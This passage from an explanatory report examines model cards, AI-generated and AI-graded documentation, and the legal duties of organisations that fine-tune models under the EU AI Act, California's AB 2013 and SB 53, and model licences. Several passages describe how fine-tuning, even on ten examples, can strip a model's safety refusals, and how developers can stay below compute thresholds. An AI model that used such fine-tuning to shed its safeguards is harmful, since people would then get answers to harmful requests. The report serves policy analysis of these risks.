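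Far fewer publishers cited secrecy, with 13% saying that competitive concerns always or often held them back. This figure probably understates the problem, because only about 7% of the invited publishers took part, and they all already shared models publicly and listed an email address. A company that guards its data closely is unlikely to be among them. Mamirov and colleagues argue that detailed disclosure can expose a company's data sources and training methods to its competitors.

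The charity has a better reason for secrecy, because its examples describe tenants' illnesses and debts. But no entry on its card quotes a message or names anyone, so it could keep the messages private and still publish the whole card, or give the card only to its trustees and tenants' representatives.

Good evidence supports the objection that model cards become box-ticking. Of the 639 environmental sections that Liang and colleagues found, 542 came word for word from the templates of automatic training tools. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not for medical diagnosis. A disclaimer can be a useful warning, but a developer can write that a model "may contain biases" without having tested it, and the sentence would be equally true of a fair model and an unfair one. The charity's entry of 30 missed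 messages out of 150 is more useful because a fairer model would have had a different result.

Mamirov and colleagues point out that documentation improves when someone can credibly check it, but that users and regulators mostly lack the means to do so. Developers usually face no penalty for leaving the bias section blank, and if they report a 12-point gap, they may lose users to a competitor who never measured bias. Requiring everyone to report results from the same test would remove that disadvantage. Users surveyed by Ajibode and colleagues favoured similar requirements, and their top choices included a mandatory card template and compulsory disclosure of parent models. Publishers preferred standard names and version numbers, which would also save them work.

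### Cards written by software

If time is the main obstacle, an AI model could write the card. Toma and colleagues gave an AI model the files from each of 48 model repositories, including any research paper, and asked it to fill in the standard template. A jury of other AI models compared each section with the files it cited. The jury found no errors in 26 of the cards, and typically found one wrong section out of 34 in the rest. Nobody checked the jury's verdicts by hand, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

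About 60% of the errors were mismatches with the cited source, such as the wrong dataset size. About 23% were guesses that the sources did not support. For example, one generated card described a model as specialising in Korean, a guess based on its name. Some mismatches arose because the sources disagreed. For OpenAI's speech model Whisper large-v3, the research paper lists 80 audio channels and the configuration file lists 128, so readers of a card that cites only one of them won't see the conflict.

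The method would probably do worse on models like the charity's than these results suggest. Toma and colleagues tested only original models, leaving out fine-tuned ones because their cards often borrow from the parent's. They also found that the research paper was the most useful input, and a housing charity doesn't write one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, built a larger test from 2,541 sets of documents and found a trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. This trade-off is particularly risky for fine-tuned models, because a program that tries to fill in every field might copy the parent's safety score into the card of a model that stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

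Software can also grade model cards. Mamirov and colleagues had AI models search the web for documentation on 50 models and mark each required item as detailed, mentioned or absent. This cost less than $3 in total, so a regulator could afford to do it for every model on a platform. But the grades measure how much a developer has disclosed, not whether it is true, so a detailed but invented safety score would get the top grade.

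Automatic records are most reliable when the training software saves them during training. It already has the starting model's checksum, the settings, the seed and the score of every run, so nobody has to remember or interpret anything. But it can't detect that one caseworker labelled nearly half of the messages unless the charity stores a name or code with each label, and it can't detect that the caseworkers changed their definition of "urgent" halfway through. The charity's staff have to record those facts while they are still labelling.

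## Legal duties of those who modify a model

A model card is voluntary unless a law or contract requires one. The charity's fine-tuning weakened its model's refusals, but another organisation built nearly everything else in the model, so it isn't obvious which of them should be held responsible for the result.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on "providers", and a developer can become one by modifying someone else's model. The Act has separate rules for models and for systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot with its interface. The model rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it generates language and took more than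 10²³ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train.

Under the EU AI Act, the legal provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carry "systemic risk". Providers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

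The EU's AI Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model legally becomes a provider. In its guidelines, the European Commission says this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

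### One case below the threshold and one above

A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats. Suppose the provider trained the charity's 8-billion-weight starting model on 15 trillion tokens. That took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and a third of it is 2.4 × 10²³.

The Act doesn't apply to the charity if it works only in Britain, so suppose it opens an office in Dublin and uses the model there. Training makes four passes over about 1.3 million tokens of messages and replies, which takes about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. This is roughly a millionth of the threshold, so the charity doesn't become the model's legal provider. Its 26 discarded runs are excluded because, for models without systemic risk, the guidelines count only computation that directly updated the model's weights.

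Suppose a health company trains the same starting model on another 6 trillion tokens of medical text and sells the result in the EU. That takes 2.9 × 10²³ operations, 40% as many as the original training used, so the company becomes the legal provider of the modified model. Its duties cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and public summary must cover the 6 trillion new tokens but not the original 15 trillion. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the company released the model under a free and open-source licence, it could skip the documentation and the representative, but not the copyright policy or the summary.

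If the company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original training took, the limit becomes a third of 10²³ operations. For an 8-billion-weight model, that is about 700 billion tokens instead of 5 trillion. A provider that keeps its figures secret can therefore make its customers' legal position worse. If the starting model has systemic risk, the limit in this situation is a third of 10²⁵ operations. A modifier who exceeds the limit with such a model also takes on the heavier duties and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

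Customers of a fine-tuning service may not count as modifiers. The guidelines leave this to be judged case by case, and suggest that who controls the weights may be an important factor. On such a service, the original provider controls them.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines don't specify who has to update the documentation for modifications below the threshold, although fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible. But the charity's provider has no way of knowing that the Dublin office's copy now refuses less often.

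### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

The Act's rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking. A company can become the legal provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much computation it uses, by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or using an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

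A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Suppose an employer buys a tool that ranks job applicants and fine-tunes it on 500 of its own past hiring decisions. If the seller's assessment didn't cover this, and the tool becomes less accurate for women, the employer has probably made a substantial modification. But fine-tuning on 500 examples is far too little to make the employer the legal provider of the underlying model.

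Someone can change a model's purpose without training it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, give the example of a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates. In their view, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if someone checks the results by hand.

The charity's labelling model is probably not high-risk, since Hacker and Holweg say that housing is not on the Act's list. The list includes systems that rank emergency calls for police, fire and ambulance services, so the charity should not let its "urgent" label decide who gets an ambulance. The charity should also write down what the model is for, because under draft guidance from May 2026, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without excluding high-risk uses, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

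The Commission could not simply copy the definition of substantial modification into its rules for models. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, note that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to change. They also doubt that providers will soon be able to predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour, and providers would need such predictions to approve these changes in advance.

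### What applies in December 2026

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules but kept the original timetable for the duties for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review.

| EU rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties of legal providers of general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
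| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content | In force, since 2 December 2026 for systems that were on the market before August |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk safety components in products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

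Fine-tuning could also end an exemption for older systems. Mayer Brown explains that systems already in service on the new dates will fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer that fine-tunes its recruitment tool in 2028 might therefore bring an exempt system under the rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

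Under the Omnibus, developers may now process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, with safeguards, even if their system isn't high-risk. The Dublin office could use this if it needed data on tenants' ethnicity to check for unfair treatment.

A developer who stays below the threshold can still be sued. The Commission's guidelines don't apply to liability law, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the directive, and so may have to pay for harm caused by a defect.

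### California's two laws

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, has no compute threshold. It applies to developers who make a generative AI system available to the public in California, and it counts anyone who substantially modifies such a system as a developer. The law defines a substantial modification as a new version or other update that materially changes how the system works or performs, and expressly includes the results of fine-tuning.

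Such a developer must post a summary of its training data online. The summary must cover 12 items, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so a company that fine-tunes a public chatbot on 2,000 examples has to describe them. The law refers to data "used by the developer", which suggests that the company need not also describe the starting model's data, though the wording can be read differently.

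AB 2013 covers many small fine-tunes that the EU's model rules leave out, but it requires developers to disclose information only about their training data. A company could fully describe its 2,000 training examples without mentioning that its chatbot had stopped refusing harmful requests. The charity's labelling model would be exempt even in California, because only staff use it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to give up trade secrets and violates their freedom of speech. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The trade-secret argument has some force for a company whose main advantage is its choice of data, but it is weaker because the summary can give a dataset's size as a range.

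SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, addresses catastrophic risk and covers only the largest models. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations for pretraining and 0.2 × 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model counts as a frontier model. The company must then publish a transparency report before deploying the model, and another before deploying a substantially modified version. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

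If a second company does the last 0.2 × 10²⁶ operations of a model's training, it probably does not count as a frontier developer under SB 53. The law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computation to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the second company used only a fifth of that. On this reading, someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals has no duties under SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered downstream developers only if they spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

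### Duties that come with the licence

Downstream developers of any size must follow the licence of the model they start from. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a fine-tuned version to include a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the new model's name with "Llama". Developers must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy. For Gemma 3, Google requires developers to pass its use restrictions on to the next user as enforceable terms and to mark the files they changed. The Apache 2.0 licence, which covers OpenAI's gpt-oss models, requires only that developers who pass the model on include the licence, keep existing notices and say which files they changed.

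Licences can address lost refusals more directly than the compute thresholds do. Meta's policy for Llama 3.2 forbids users from intentionally removing safety measures, however little compute they use. But it doesn't cover accidental removal, and none of these licences requires a safety test after fine-tuning. Licences also depend on their owners' willingness to enforce them, and the terms are easily lost when people share models without documenting the licence.

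Licence terms also affect who can use the EU's open-source exemption. The European Commission accepts licences that require credit to the original developer or put proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, but not licences that ban commercial use or require companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence. Llama 3.1's licence requires this of companies with more than 700 million monthly users. If the health company had started from Llama 3.1 and had to keep that restriction, it probably couldn't claim the exemption for its own version.

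### What a compute threshold misses

The charity used a millionth of the computation that would have made it a legal provider, yet its model became 13 times as likely to answer a harmful request. Deliberately removing safety training can take even less computation. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. The health company passes the threshold by training on 6 trillion tokens, but its model might remain as safe as before.

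Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, list this among the weaknesses of compute thresholds. They add that a developer can stop training just below the threshold. Thresholds based on the cost of a modification or the amount of data have the same problems.

The Commission accepts that computation is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. It chose computation because developers can estimate it fairly easily, and it wanted a test that wouldn't burden the many small organisations that have to apply it. It made the threshold relative because the same new data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat large and small models differently. It expects few modifications to reach the one-third threshold now, but thinks more may as developers spend more on them.

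These reasons support the duties on documentation and copyright well, because a modification that uses a third of the original computation normally involves a lot of new data, which regulators and copyright owners have good reason to ask about. They work less well for safety. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change a model's systemic risk, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. OpenAI tried to do this by testing altered versions of gpt-oss before release. But only providers of models with systemic risk have to assess such risks, and the charity's starting model was trained with less than a tenth of the computation at which the Act presumes that risk. For models of that size, the Act's model rules don't require anyone to check how a small fine-tune affects refusals.

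The guidelines could be read more strictly, since the one-third threshold is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the model has changed significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers only in exceptional cases, specifically above that threshold. A developer who relied on the FAQ would have a good argument against a fine.

A lower threshold would not solve the problem. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes counting fine-tuning towards existing thresholds once it exceeds 15% of the original computation, but the charity would still use far less than that. The proposal would help when companies divide up the training of a very capable model. Suppose one company uses 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations and another adds 0.25 × 10²⁵, or 31%. The total is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the second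 company is below the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's consultation draft had a separate test for such cases, which the final rules for modifiers leave out.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the one-third threshold but add a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a legal provider if it crossed the threshold or if the scan found a major risk. One of their examples is fine-tuning on skewed demographic data for use in housing, so the charity might well count as a provider because of the growing gap between fluent speakers and learners of English. The scan would target risk better than a computation threshold does, but it requires the developer to notice the problem, and even machine-learning researchers often can't do that from the training data alone.

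Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour directly, by comparing the two models' abilities or their answers to the same questions. They leave it to policymakers to decide how large a change makes a new model. The choice of questions matters as much as the threshold. If 10 of 1,000 test questions are harmful requests and the fine-tuned model changes only its answers to those ten, the two models disagree on just 1% of the questions. Two versions of a harmless model that differ only in random seed can disagree on more. A useful test would therefore need to score refusals separately. It would also take more work than estimating computation, though the charity has already run its 200 harmful requests before and after training.

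Legal duties on modifiers will do little about people who deliberately remove a model's refusals and upload the result anonymously. This is one reason to regulate original providers as well, which Williams and colleagues expect to be necessary, though they warn that providers might respond by restricting harmless modifications too. They would add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise risk to an unacceptable level. They also suggest borrowing a rule from food safety that requires each business to know who supplied a product and who bought it. Under a similar rule, a fine-tuner would record which model it started from and what it changed, so that a regulator could trace the fault to its source after a serious incident.
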